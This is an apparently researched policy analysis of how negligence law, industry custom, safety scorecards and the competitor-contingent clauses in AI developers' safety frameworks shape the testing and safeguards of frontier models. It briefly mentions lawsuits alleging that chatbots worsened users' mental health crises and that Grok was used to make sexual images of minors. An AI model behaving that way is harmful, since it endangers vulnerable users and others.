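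#### The monitor that nobody could stop using

Gibson's main example is electronic fetal monitoring, which records a baby's heartbeat continuously during labour. Doctors hoped it would reveal a lack of oxygen early enough to prevent brain damage, and they adopted it before anyone had tested it properly. In the first randomised trial, in 1976, it did not improve outcomes. In most later trials, it was no better at preventing death or lasting injury than checking the heartbeat at intervals with a stethoscope. It did reduce seizures in newborns, but the seizures apparently caused no permanent harm.

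Doctors nevertheless used electronic fetal monitoring in 43% of American births in 1980, 62% in 1988 and 85% in 2002. Abnormal readings led to more caesarean sections, which carry risks for the mother. The share of babies born by caesarean rose from 5% before the monitors arrived to almost 25%, while cerebral palsy among babies born at term stayed at one or two in 1,000. One study estimated that doctors would carry out 2,324 needless interventions for each one that might prevent a case of cerebral palsy.

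Fear of lawsuits was only one reason doctors used the monitors. Doctors also sincerely believed in them at first, manufacturers promoted them, and patients probably asked for them. Liability better explains why doctors kept using the monitors than why they started. By the time the evidence was available, most obstetricians used them, and anyone who stopped would have had to explain that choice to a jury if a baby was born with brain damage. Even doctors who publicly supported the stethoscope admitted that they would keep using the monitor.

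This kind of upward ratchet adds precautions without improving safety. It also complicates the case for a non-regression rule. A rule that forbade AI developers to drop any test they had once adopted would preserve useless tests along with good ones. A better rule would protect the level of safety or the ability to detect danger, and let developers retire a test once evidence shows that it adds nothing.

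#### Why the direction could reverse for AI

The same process can lower a standard. Gibson draws on an economic model by Calfee and Craswell, in which people take more care than a vague rule requires if extra care costs little and even careful people risk liability. They take less if doing so saves a lot and they probably won't be held liable. Gibson gives the example of a speed limit that is reset each day to the previous day's average speed. If tickets are rare and drivers are in a hurry, the limit rises until it no longer restrains anyone.

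Doctors tend towards too much care partly because somebody else usually pays for the extra test, and the doctor may earn a fee from it. An AI developer pays for its own tests and may lose weeks of sales while it runs them. If a disaster is unlikely and hard to trace to one company's model, the developer has a reason to do slightly less than its rivals. In the earlier calculation, if everybody does one test fewer than the courts require and the courts follow custom completely, the number of required tests falls from ten to nine, then to eight.

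Developers could still adopt more precautions that are cheap and visible. A developer can run a familiar benchmark in an afternoon and add ten pages about it to a safety report, which might impress a jury even if the result means little. Custom among AI developers could therefore shift towards more paperwork and less of the slow, expensive testing that finds hidden abilities.

### Whether custom discourages better methods

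Parchomovsky and Stein (2008), in *Torts and Innovation*, argue that liability based on custom protects people who copy conventional methods and penalises people who improve on them, which is nearly the opposite of Gibson's complaint.

Their example is a doctor called Jane who invents a better way to stabilise the heads of car-crash victims with back injuries. The customary method permanently injures 50 of every 1,000 patients and Jane's injures 20, at the same cost. Doctors who use the customary method can defend themselves in court by showing that they followed custom, so they may win every case and pay nothing. Doctors who use Jane's method lack that defence and may have to compensate all 20 injured patients, which would cost them $20 million at an assumed $1 million per injury.

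Expecting this, Jane may never develop the method, or may develop it but not use it. Inventors may also favor small improvements on customary techniques because these are easier to defend in court. Parchomovsky and Stein accept that plenty of innovation happens anyway, and that large improvements will probably still succeed. Their argument relies on incentives and a hypothetical example, so it doesn't show how many inventions are lost. Other parts of American law encourage innovation. Henderson (2016), in *Torts v. Technology*, points out that limited liability for shareholders encourages investors to take risks on new technology.

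The two complaints can be reconciled because custom makes it legally safer for a doctor to add a precaution than to replace one. A doctor who adds an ultrasound to the usual examination has still done everything that custom requires, so the addition carries little legal risk. Jane's method replaces the customary treatment, so whenever it fails, the doctor can be asked why they abandoned that treatment.

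AI testing could develop in the same way. Suppose every developer runs the same 100 hacking tasks, and one company invents a better test that costs no more. If the company drops the old tasks and its model later helps someone commit a crime, the victim's lawyer will ask why it left out a test that all its competitors ran. The company can avoid that question by running both, but then it pays for two tests and has less time for other work.

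Parchomovsky and Stein propose two remedies. Courts could stop giving custom special weight and compare the costs and benefits of each method directly, or they could give innovations the same legal status as custom. Direct comparison would have protected Jane, because the new method was better at the same price. It would also make verdicts harder to predict, and courts rely on custom partly because it makes them predictable. Giving innovations the same status as custom would require someone to decide which ones deserve it. For AI tests, a regulator could do this through a register like the one Eder and colleagues propose.

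### Custom in claims against AI developers

Injured people in the United States can sue AI developers under existing law, and Lawfare argues that courts can allow negligence claims without new legislation. In a February 2026 article, *When AI causes harm*, Yahoudai and Washington-Rothbaum describe suits alleging that chatbots worsened users' mental health crises and failed to escalate warning signs. The plaintiffs rely on ordinary negligence and on product liability, the law on defective products. Because these suits concern individual users, they may offer little guidance on how thoroughly a developer must test for large-scale risks.

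The most systematic evidence on how courts treat industry standards comes from older technologies. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) surveys reported decisions involving products from railways and cars to medical devices and digital platforms. Following a standard almost never settled the case in the company's favour, and breaking one was rarely enough to make the company lose. Courts asked what a standard was supposed to prove, whether it covered the danger in question and whether it reflected what people knew at the time. Many disputes were about whether the jury should hear about the standard at all.

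They expect courts to be at least as cautious with AI standards, which have appeared unusually early, before engineers have settled on stable methods or learned much from accidents. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, a company that follows a formally adopted European standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. An American jury could find a developer careless even after hearing that it followed the same standard. An injured person could also use the standard as evidence, for instance to show that a safer method was feasible when the company released its model.

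A lawyer writing in Corporate Compliance Insights similarly expects courts to define reasonable care using industry practice, voluntary frameworks, expert testimony and companies' internal policies. If a developer's ambitious policy can become evidence against it, its lawyers have a reason to recommend a vaguer one, a problem similar to the ratchet effect. Investigating dangers also creates legal risk, because a developer that finds a serious flaw and releases the model anyway has created proof that it knew.

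Scholars also disagree about whether AI developers should get the deference that doctors get. Choi's *AI Malpractice* (2024) would start with strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. As AI becomes part of ordinary life, Choi would move to reasonable care where experts can agree on a minimum, and to the malpractice standard where they can't and the work depends on professional judgement.

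Under strict liability, rivals' practice would not matter, because matching it would be no defence. A developer would instead compare the cost of a test with the compensation it might save. Strict liability works less well for the largest disasters, in which the damage could exceed everything the company owns.

The malpractice standard would be more lenient, and perhaps far too lenient if courts adopted it now. AI has no settled norms for responsible release, according to a Jotwell review of Choi's article (Jotwell is an online journal about legal scholarship). A developer could therefore claim to have done all that custom requires and escape liability for unintended harm, leaving the public to bear that harm. Hand drew the opposite conclusion from the absence of a custom on the tugs. The owner had no common practice to cite as a defense, and so was liable for failing to use a cheap device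 that a more careful company used.

The same reasoning is starting to apply to people who don't use AI. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce stated that a professional can fall below the required standard of care by failing to use it (Frank and Costa, 2026, *What To Know As Legal Duty To Consider AI Takes Shape*). An accountant who misses a fraud that a cheap and reliable AI tool would have caught could be in much the same position as the owner of the *Hooper*, even if most accountants still didn't use such tools.

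## Scorecards of AI developers: how far practice differs and whether it has risen

A court usually must establish an industry's practice from witness testimony after something has gone wrong. For AI developers, two nonprofits already publish comparisons. SaferAI scores the commitments in companies' safety frameworks. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and its later editions, a panel of experts grades a wider range of conduct, including how companies test their models and treat whistleblowers.

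Safety frameworks spread through the industry in little more than two years. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), companies began publishing them in September 2023, and sixteen companies agreed to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Four more joined later, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published one. California's law requiring published frameworks took effect only after that, so the practice of publishing them can spread without a legal duty to match other companies.

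### What the frameworks promise

In an assessment from March 2026, SaferAI scored those twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, which it derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% on one it could hardly meet better. A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may consider" doing it.

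The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Analysis includes deciding how much risk is acceptable and which test results should trigger action. Treatment covers safeguards, security and continued testing. Governance concerns who makes the decisions and who can challenge them.

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%, though SaferAI had helped to write its framework. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

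These scores are very low partly because SaferAI set a demanding standard. Its criteria draw on practices that airlines and nuclear operators took decades to develop, and SaferAI calls the benchmark aspirational. The differences between companies are therefore more informative than their distance from 100%. The March scores predate Anthropic's current framework. SaferAI has since updated its ratings, in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

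A high score does not prove that a company keeps its promises. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the safety report it had promised in its framework. A company can also do more than it writes down. SaferAI gave Anthropic no credit for a method of searching for unexpected dangers that its researchers had described in 2022, because the framework didn't commit the company to using it.

### How to calculate the peer ceiling

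SaferAI calculates the peer ceiling by taking the highest score any company achieved on each criterion, then finding the weighted average of those scores. Suppose there are two companies and two criteria of equal weight. The first company scores 90% for protecting employees who report problems and 10% for drawing out its model's full ability in tests. The second scores 50% on both. Each company averages 50%, but the peer ceiling is 70%, the average of the best scores on the two criteria (90% and 50%). The first company could reach it by copying the second company's tests.

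The ceiling is higher than the best company's score whenever no single company is best at everything. For the twelve frameworks, SaferAI puts it at 54%, three times the median and 20 percentage points above Anthropic. (Its conclusion gives 51% instead, which matches a ceiling of 28% for analysing risks. But 28% is simply OpenAI's own score in that group, and other companies beat OpenAI on some of the criteria in it. SaferAI's other figures, 39% for the group and 54% overall, make more sense.)

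The ceiling also depends on how finely the assessors divide the work. Taking the best company's score in each of the four groups gives a ceiling of 37.5%, barely above Anthropic's 34%. Taking the best score on each smaller item raises it to 54%, because companies that are mediocre overall sometimes score very well on a single item.

It is uncertain whether any company could reach 54%. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, according to SaferAI) scored highest. The leaders may have something to learn from smaller competitors, but a company can also promise elaborate precautions for very dangerous models more easily if it isn't close to building one.

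### Where copying would help, and where it would not

| Group of criteria | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling | Gap between median and ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% | 55 points |
| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% | 33 points |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% | 31 points |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% | 22 points |

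Governance is the area where companies would improve most by matching their best peers. For instance, G42 has a committee of senior managers dedicated to AI risk and scores 90% on that criterion, while Meta scores 25% and the other ten companies score zero. Banks have long had such committees, so the ten companies would not need to invent anything.

Copying achieves much less where no company has a good method. No company scores above 10% for setting measurable limits on how often its safeguards against misuse may fail, such as a rule that fewer than 1% of attempts to trick the model may succeed. Almost nothing would change if all twelve copied the best of them. SaferAI suggests that companies may need to adopt existing practices in governance but invent new methods in risk analysis. A duty to match one's peers can solve only the problem of adoption.

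The EU Code's state-of-the-art duties include working out how a model could cause harm and estimating the risk, which belong to the two groups with the lowest ceilings. For governance, the Code mostly relies on a list of suitable arrangements. This is sensible, because a list works well when other industries have already settled what good practice looks like. But the moving standard then applies largely where AI developers have the least to learn from each other. Reading "state of the art" as the best known method matters most in those areas, because it brings in methods from outside the companies.

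Drawing out a model's full ability before measuring it is a partial exception. OpenAI scores 90% for explaining how its methods achieve this, Anthropic and Microsoft score 75%, and five companies score zero. The gap is similar for the timing of tests. Anthropic gets full marks for committing to a schedule based on both elapsed time and added computing power, and Naver, a South Korean company, gets 90%, while seven companies get 10% or less. A state-of-the-art duty could greatly improve the lowest-scoring companies' practice in both areas.

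#### Which of the Code's measures had precedents

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* found relevant passages for most of the draft Code's safety measures, and SaferAI's scores give a rough indication of how strong a precedent those passages set. Precedents are strong for rules on who decides whether to release a model, where nine of the twelve companies score 50% or more. They are fairly strong for security, where Amazon scores 74% for a detailed account of its encryption and other protections. For safeguards against misuse of a released model, the best score is only 40%.

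Some measures have hardly any precedent to copy. In SaferAI's ratings, no company scores above 10% for having a process to find kinds of risk that it hasn't already listed, and all twelve score zero for promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report. Yet the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credits the Chinese developer Z.ai with letting outside evaluators publish their results uncensored. SaferAI did not score Z.ai because it has no published framework. The level that a peer-relative standard requires therefore depends on which companies the regulator counts as peers.

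That winter panel concluded that companies' practices fell below the Code's level, for example on independent oversight and measurable thresholds. However, it used the Code only as one point of reference and did not assess whether any company was breaking it.

### Promises that became weaker

SaferAI compared successive versions of two companies' frameworks and found that both had become weaker in places. In its draft of February 2025, xAI committed to letting outside experts test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in some cases. In the final version of August 2025, it dropped the first commitment and said only that it "may" notify law enforcement. The draft had also named specific levels of dangerous ability. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the level for hacking, and the final version omitted these levels.

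Google DeepMind's framework came to cover more dangers, including models that manipulate people. The Future of Life Institute counts this as progress, but the framework also became vaguer. An earlier version set one threshold at a model that could substantially speed up AI research, for example to twice the pace of 2020 to 2024. The next version refers only to "historical rates" and replaces the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", which makes it harder to find out who is responsible.

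SaferAI draws only cautious conclusions from this, because a company may rewrite a promise that was a bad one, or simplify a document without changing what its staff do. Neither company clearly justified its changes, so outsiders can't tell whether either explanation applies. By contrast, when Anthropic dropped its promise in February 2026 to pause on its own, it published a long explanation. The Code's requirement to record how and why a framework changed should at least make such explanations available to the AI Office.

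The Future of Life Institute found that by summer 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on competitors' conduct. One expert on its review panel thought that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Although Anthropic's framework now committed the company to less, the panel raised its grade from C in summer 2025 to B− a year later because the reviewers valued its detailed thresholds and outside reviews.

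SaferAI's overall scores hardly changed between its 2025 ratings and March 2026. In 2025, Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. In March 2026, none of the five scored higher, and three had lost one or two points. Comparisons with the first ratings, from October 2024, are less useful because at that time SaferAI also counted research papers and reports on individual models.

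### One index, three editions

The Future of Life Institute has published three comparable editions of its index, in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. Experts give each company a letter grade in up to six domains. The institute converts the grades into numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, averages them across experts within each domain, and then averages the domains. The table gives the overall scores and the grades for risk assessment, the domain closest to the Code's testing duties. This domain includes tests for dangerous abilities and access for outside testers.

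| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Risk assessment grades, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+, B, C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | C, B, C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | C−, C+, C+ |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | D, D, D+ |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | F, D, D− |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | F, D+, F |
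| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | F, D, F |

Alibaba Cloud joined the index in winter with 0.98 and fell to 0.87 the following summer. Mistral AI joined in summer 2026 and came last with 0.33.

Between the two summers, the leader's score barely changed, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind came closer to it and Meta also improved. xAI lost almost half its score. The seven companies' average rose from 1.40 to 1.64 in winter, then lost most of that gain, falling to 1.47.

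#### How far the scores are comparable

The panel grew from six experts to eight and then shrank to seven, and only four people served on all three panels. Not every expert grades every domain. If three experts grade a domain and one of them gives a company a C+ instead of a C, the company's overall score rises by about 0.02. Anthropic's score rose by that much over the year, so we can't tell from this gain whether Anthropic improved.

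The larger changes are harder to attribute to a stricter or more generous panel, which would tend to move all the companies in the same direction. Meta rose by 0.26 while xAI fell by 0.58. But experts also differ in what they value, so one new panelist who cares a great deal about whistleblowers could raise some companies' scores and lower others'.

The list of indicators also grew, from 33 to 35 to 37. For the winter edition, the institute couldn't repeat two security tests on newer models, so it replaced them with a set of benchmarks. It also began to count whether companies had signed the EU Code and two other public commitments. In summer 2026 it added indicators for companies' response to serious incidents and their work for the military. The experts decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator within a domain, so nobody can recalculate a score on the old list by subtracting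 the new indicators.

The two Chinese companies' scores rose sharply in winter, perhaps partly because the institute had also started giving the experts an explanation of Chinese regulation. It did this because it worried that earlier grades had favoured countries where companies publish voluntary commitments. The experts still received this explanation in summer 2026, when both companies' scores fell again, so it can't account for the fall.

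xAI's decline is partly about openness. Its grade for governance fell from C− to F between the two summers and its grade for sharing information from C+ to D, and in 2026 it failed to return the institute's questionnaire for the first time. But the experts also criticised it over reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors. Its risk assessment grade actually rose, from F to D−. An overall score can therefore fall while testing improves, which makes it a poor measure of a duty that is mainly about testing.

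#### What happened to testing

The risk assessment domain is a better basis for comparison because its six indicators stayed essentially the same. Anthropic had a C+ in both summers, while OpenAI rose from C to C+ and Google DeepMind from C− to C+. The two caught up with Anthropic, as one would expect if companies copied each other, but the grades can't show whether they did. The other companies remained far behind these three.

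The best practice seems to have got worse in one respect: the use of human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments that measure how much an AI model helps people do something harmful. In summer 2025, Anthropic was the only company in the Future of Life Institute's index to have run trials with human participants on biological risks. By winter, the institute was criticising Anthropic for leaving such a trial out of its latest assessments. In summer 2026, the experts found that no company had run one for the flagship model under review, although companies may have done so for other models.

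If "state of the art" meant the best company's current practice, the required level would have fallen when Anthropic stopped running uplift trials, and no developer would have been in breach. Under a standard based on the best known method, developers would still have to run the trials unless they had found something at least as good. A regulator looking only at average grades might not notice that the trials had stopped.

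Independent checking has also made little progress. According to the Future of Life Institute, almost no company has its safety tests independently reviewed, and some developers pay the outsiders who test their models. OpenAI disclosed that its own staff had used a model widely for some time before outsiders finished testing it. The institute recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before its staff start using a model widely. No other company explained how outside testing related to its internal use, so competitors may have the same weakness without having been criticized for it.

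### Different scorecards, different leaders

SaferAI places Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, while the Future of Life Institute's experts place Google DeepMind well ahead. A third scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The rankings differ mainly because SaferAI counts only explicit commitments in frameworks, while the other two also consider published safety research and reports on individual models, where Google DeepMind is stronger. Meta's framework describes in some detail how a model could lead to a disaster, whereas Google DeepMind's often states only what the company may do.

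So a rule that required companies to match "the best developer" would have to specify what that developer must be best at. Using the best practice on each criterion avoids this problem, but then somebody has to choose the criteria. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), the institute's scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs and are more useful for comparing how suppliers govern themselves.

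### Too early to credit or blame the Code

The Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence for its summer 2025 edition about two weeks before the Code appeared, so that edition is a useful baseline. Of the companies in all three editions, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI signed at least the safety chapter. Their scores fell by an average of 0.03 between the two summers, but rose by an average of 0.15 if xAI is excluded. The scores of Meta, Z.ai and DeepSeek, which the institute was still urging to sign in December 2025, rose by an average of 0.21.

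This comparison gives no sign that signing made companies improve faster, but it is a very weak test. Seven companies are too few, they chose whether to sign, and low scorers have more room to improve. Most importantly, evidence for the latest edition ended on 3 June 2026, two months before the AI Office could enforce anything, so the scores only reflect what companies did while the Code was mostly a promise. An edition based on evidence from 2027 would be the first to cover a full year in which breaking that promise could be expensive.

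Mistral AI's position is also hard to interpret. It signed the Code, came last in the index and has published no safety framework. But the lack of a public framework does not prove a breach, because the Code requires companies to give their frameworks to the AI Office, and its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models.

### A benchmark that companies do not set

The peer ceiling and the rankings both depend on what companies already do or write. A survey of independent experts could instead ask what a careful developer ought to do. The Future of Life Institute's panel is a small version of this. Its experts grade against absolute standards, so the best company doesn't automatically get an A. No company has scored above C+ overall in these three editions.

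A benchmark based on a survey of experts would not fall just because every developer had stopped running uplift trials. It could also include methods that no company has adopted, which a standard based on developers' best current practice never does. But experts do not pay for the tests they recommend, and they may agree that developers should test for hacking ability without agreeing on how. A survey would therefore be most useful to the AI Office if it covered particular methods and their costs, and was repeated every year with the same questions and far more than seven respondents.

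## AI developers' own promises about matching or undercutting rivals

Some AI developers' safety frameworks contain competitor-contingent clauses, which are promises whose strength depends on what rivals do. Such a clause can commit a company to match a careful rival, or let the company relax its safeguards because a rival is careless. No regulator required these clauses, so they show which kind of peer-relative standard developers choose when they write the rules themselves.

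### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy required Anthropic to introduce stricter safeguards if a model developed certain dangerous abilities, such as helping to create biological weapons, and to pause development if it couldn't do so. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund's analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI.

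Anthropic counts this as a success for its race to the top, and points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Imitation plausibly explains both. Williams and Freund write that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and even Zvi Mowshowitz's highly critical commentary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with getting these two companies to write theirs. But OpenAI also had another reason to write a framework, because the British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

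Imitation explains the later frameworks less well. The companies that made the Seoul promise had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish a framework. Nine of the twelve frameworks appeared after Seoul, most of them close to the Paris deadline. Rivalry alone would not explain why so many companies published in the same few weeks. Anthropic's example may still have had an indirect effect, because the Seoul promise described much the same kind of document that Anthropic had already published. Even so, at least eight of the companies that made the promise had not published a framework by December 2025.

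No law yet required these first frameworks, but some companies probably expected one. That gave them a reason to publish a policy they could accept and hope that lawmakers would copy it, much like the leading firm that commits itself early in the model by Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell. Anthropic said it hoped its policy would inform legislation. California, New York and the EU later began to require such frameworks. These laws matter more for the future, because a large developer covered by them can weaken its framework but can't simply withdraw it.

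There is good evidence that publishing a framework became normal, and some evidence that Anthropic's example helped. But this is a race to the top in paperwork, which takes little effort, and the evidence about the safeguards themselves is weaker. Anthropic built filters that block requests for help with biological weapons, and reports that some other companies have since introduced similar ones. This comes closer to a real race to the top, but Anthropic doesn't show that its rivals were copying it, and they may have been responding to the same danger at the same time. SaferAI's scores for the frameworks barely changed between 2025 and March 2026.

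### Anthropic's change of starting point

Anthropic's first policy already had a very narrow exception for what competitors do, which Williams and Freund quote in a footnote. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and Anthropic's own AI could help prevent it.

The second version, of October 2024, widened the exception considerably. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The exception no longer required the other developer to be a bad actor or a catastrophe to be imminent. In such a case, Anthropic said it would also invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

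In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself on its first page as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Many readers took this to mean that the company would stop training or deploying such models if it lacked those safeguards.

Version 3.0, of February 2026, removed that language. Anthropic promised to maintain its existing safeguards whatever its rivals did, but it turned the strongest future measures into recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. One is roughly Security Level 4, a standard from the research organisation RAND that would protect a model from theft even by state-level attackers. Anthropic also added a promise to try to match a rival's better safeguards when it could do so at comparable cost.

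Williams and Freund say the starting point has changed. Anthropic used to start from a high level of safeguards and could go lower if competitors did not keep up. Now it starts from a lower level and goes higher if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. For example, suppose full safeguards for a very powerful future model are worth 60 points, and the measures Anthropic promises unconditionally are worth 40.

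| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Required under the second version | Required under version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All relevant rivals have safeguards worth 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Anthropic has a clear lead | 60 | 60 |
| One rival is going ahead with weak safeguards | Possibly less than 60 | 40 |
| Little, because the rivals are secretive | 60 | 40 |

The two versions lead to the same result when everyone is known to be careful. They differ most in the last row. The old version let Anthropic do less only if it had evidence that a rival was careless, whereas the new one requires it to do more only if it has evidence that its rivals are careful. The last row is likely to be a common case because AI developers keep a great deal secret.

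### What Appendix A requires

Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains the clauses that depend on what competitors do. The table summarises them as of version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| **Clear lead.** Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | It will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has one or loses its lead |
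| **Careful rivals.** Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | It will "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors", and delay until it can |
| **A better safeguard.** Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at comparable or lower cost | It will "make a significant effort to meet or exceed that performance standard", but will not necessarily delay anything |

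A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts if AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, probably because AI is doing much of the research. In the second case, the trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The promise about careful rivals is demanding when it applies, because Anthropic would have to hold back a model until it caught up. But a single careless competitor is enough to stop the promise from applying. If there are four relevant rivals and each has an 80% chance of being demonstrably careful, independently of the others, the chance that all four are is only about 41%. Anthropic also acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether one of these situations has arisen and will have to use its judgement.

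The first two situations also leave a gap between them. If Anthropic and one careless rival both have highly capable models, Anthropic has no clear lead and its rivals are not all careful, so neither promise to delay applies. Yet this is probably the most dangerous of the likely cases.

The promise about better safeguards is the closest thing in any of these frameworks to a voluntary "at least the best" rule, and it applies to one safeguard at a time. Suppose a rival's filter stops 99% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon and Anthropic's stops 95%. If the rival spends $5 million a year on its filter and Anthropic could match it for the same amount, Anthropic has to make a serious attempt to do so. If matching it would cost Anthropic $20 million because its models run differently, the clause doesn't apply. Even when the clause applies, a serious attempt that fails satisfies it.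 The rival also has to reveal that its filter is better, so competitors gain a little power over Anthropic only if they publish good evidence.

These clauses do not maintain a developer's standard after a rival lowers its own. If the rival drops its filter next year, Appendix A no longer gives Anthropic a reason to aim for 99%. The policy's closest equivalent to a non-regression rule is a separate promise that does not mention rivals. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to "maintain equally or more robust measures over time". The company's board can amend that promise too, but only publicly.

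### Clauses at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

The other leading developers' clauses mostly work in the opposite direction. Companies revise these documents often, and the wording described here dates from 2025.

If another developer releases a dangerously capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company reduce the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, announce the change publicly and judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than the other developer.

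That last condition only requires OpenAI to do better than the worst developer. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests and the careless rival's stop 50%, the condition alone would let OpenAI drop to 51%. The requirement not to add meaningfully to the risk should prevent such a drop, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that requirement.

In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind describes its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warns that whether it adopts them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. This policy is looser than OpenAI's clause because it sets no conditions for doing less. The framework came a year before Anthropic moved its strongest measures into industry-wide recommendations.

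The definition of danger in Meta's framework of February 2025 depends on what rivals have released, although the framework has no separate clause about them. Its most serious category was for models that would *uniquely* enable a catastrophe, meaning one that people could not cause with existing tools and resources. A Meta model may therefore fall outside that category once a competitor's equally dangerous model is freely available. The EU Code similarly lifts its security duties for models weaker than one that anybody can download.

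| Clause | Can it raise the company's safeguards? | Can it lower them? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, clear lead | Yes, to a level that does not depend on rivals | No, but the extra requirement ends with the lead |
| Anthropic, careful rivals | Yes, to the rivals' level | No, but the extra requirement ends if one rival becomes careless |
| Anthropic, a better safeguard | Yes, if the attempt succeeds | No |
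| OpenAI, careless rival (2025) | No | Yes, but not to the rival's level |
| Google DeepMind, adoption by others (2025) | No | Yes |
| Meta, unique danger (2025) | No | Yes, as other models become more dangerous |

Anthropic's clauses do best in this comparison, partly because the company had already lowered the level they start from. The table also omits a part of Anthropic's policy that can justify accepting more risk. Under it, Anthropic may go ahead with a model partly because other companies' models already make the world about as dangerous. It must then publish an analysis comparing its safeguards with competitors' and describing what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must both approve the report.

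The reasoning behind such comparisons is sound for a single company but can be disastrous when several companies follow it. Suppose five developers each have a model that could help a terrorist, who needs only one. If one developer fixes its model, the terrorist can use another, so each developer can truthfully argue that its own safeguards would make almost no difference. If all five accept that argument, none of them fixes its model, even though they could have removed the danger if they had all done so.

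Exceptions may also spread by imitation. Anthropic's wider exception of October 2024 came before Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's clauses of 2025, much as its first framework had come before theirs. The order does not prove copying in either case. But if Anthropic deserves credit for the spread of frameworks, it may also deserve some blame for the spread of escape clauses.

### The argument over collective action

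Anthropic defends version 3.0 by arguing that the total risk from all developers is what matters to society. If one careful company paused while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the company that paused would fall behind and lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic concedes that this had not yet happened when it changed the policy, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

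It gave other reasons too. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous, because its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge but longer studies were inconclusive about the danger. Some of the strictest measures were also beyond any single company. RAND had called its highest security level "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

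Williams and Freund add a reason that resembles the ratchet effect. Under the old policy, if Anthropic declared that a model had crossed a threshold, it would have to pay for very expensive safeguards or even pause, so it had a motive not to declare it. A promise that is too hard to keep can therefore make a company less honest about what its models can do. Under the new policy, Anthropic must publish a report on the overall level of risk every three to six months, and it can admit there that the risk is high without having to pause.

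They were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive. They think it is better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place promises that Anthropic would break under pressure, and that the promise to match better safeguards supports a race to the top. But they also worry that other companies will use Anthropic's retreat as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta retreated from their own pledges to pause, which fits this worry, but the 2025 clauses show that some of the weakening came before Anthropic's retreat.

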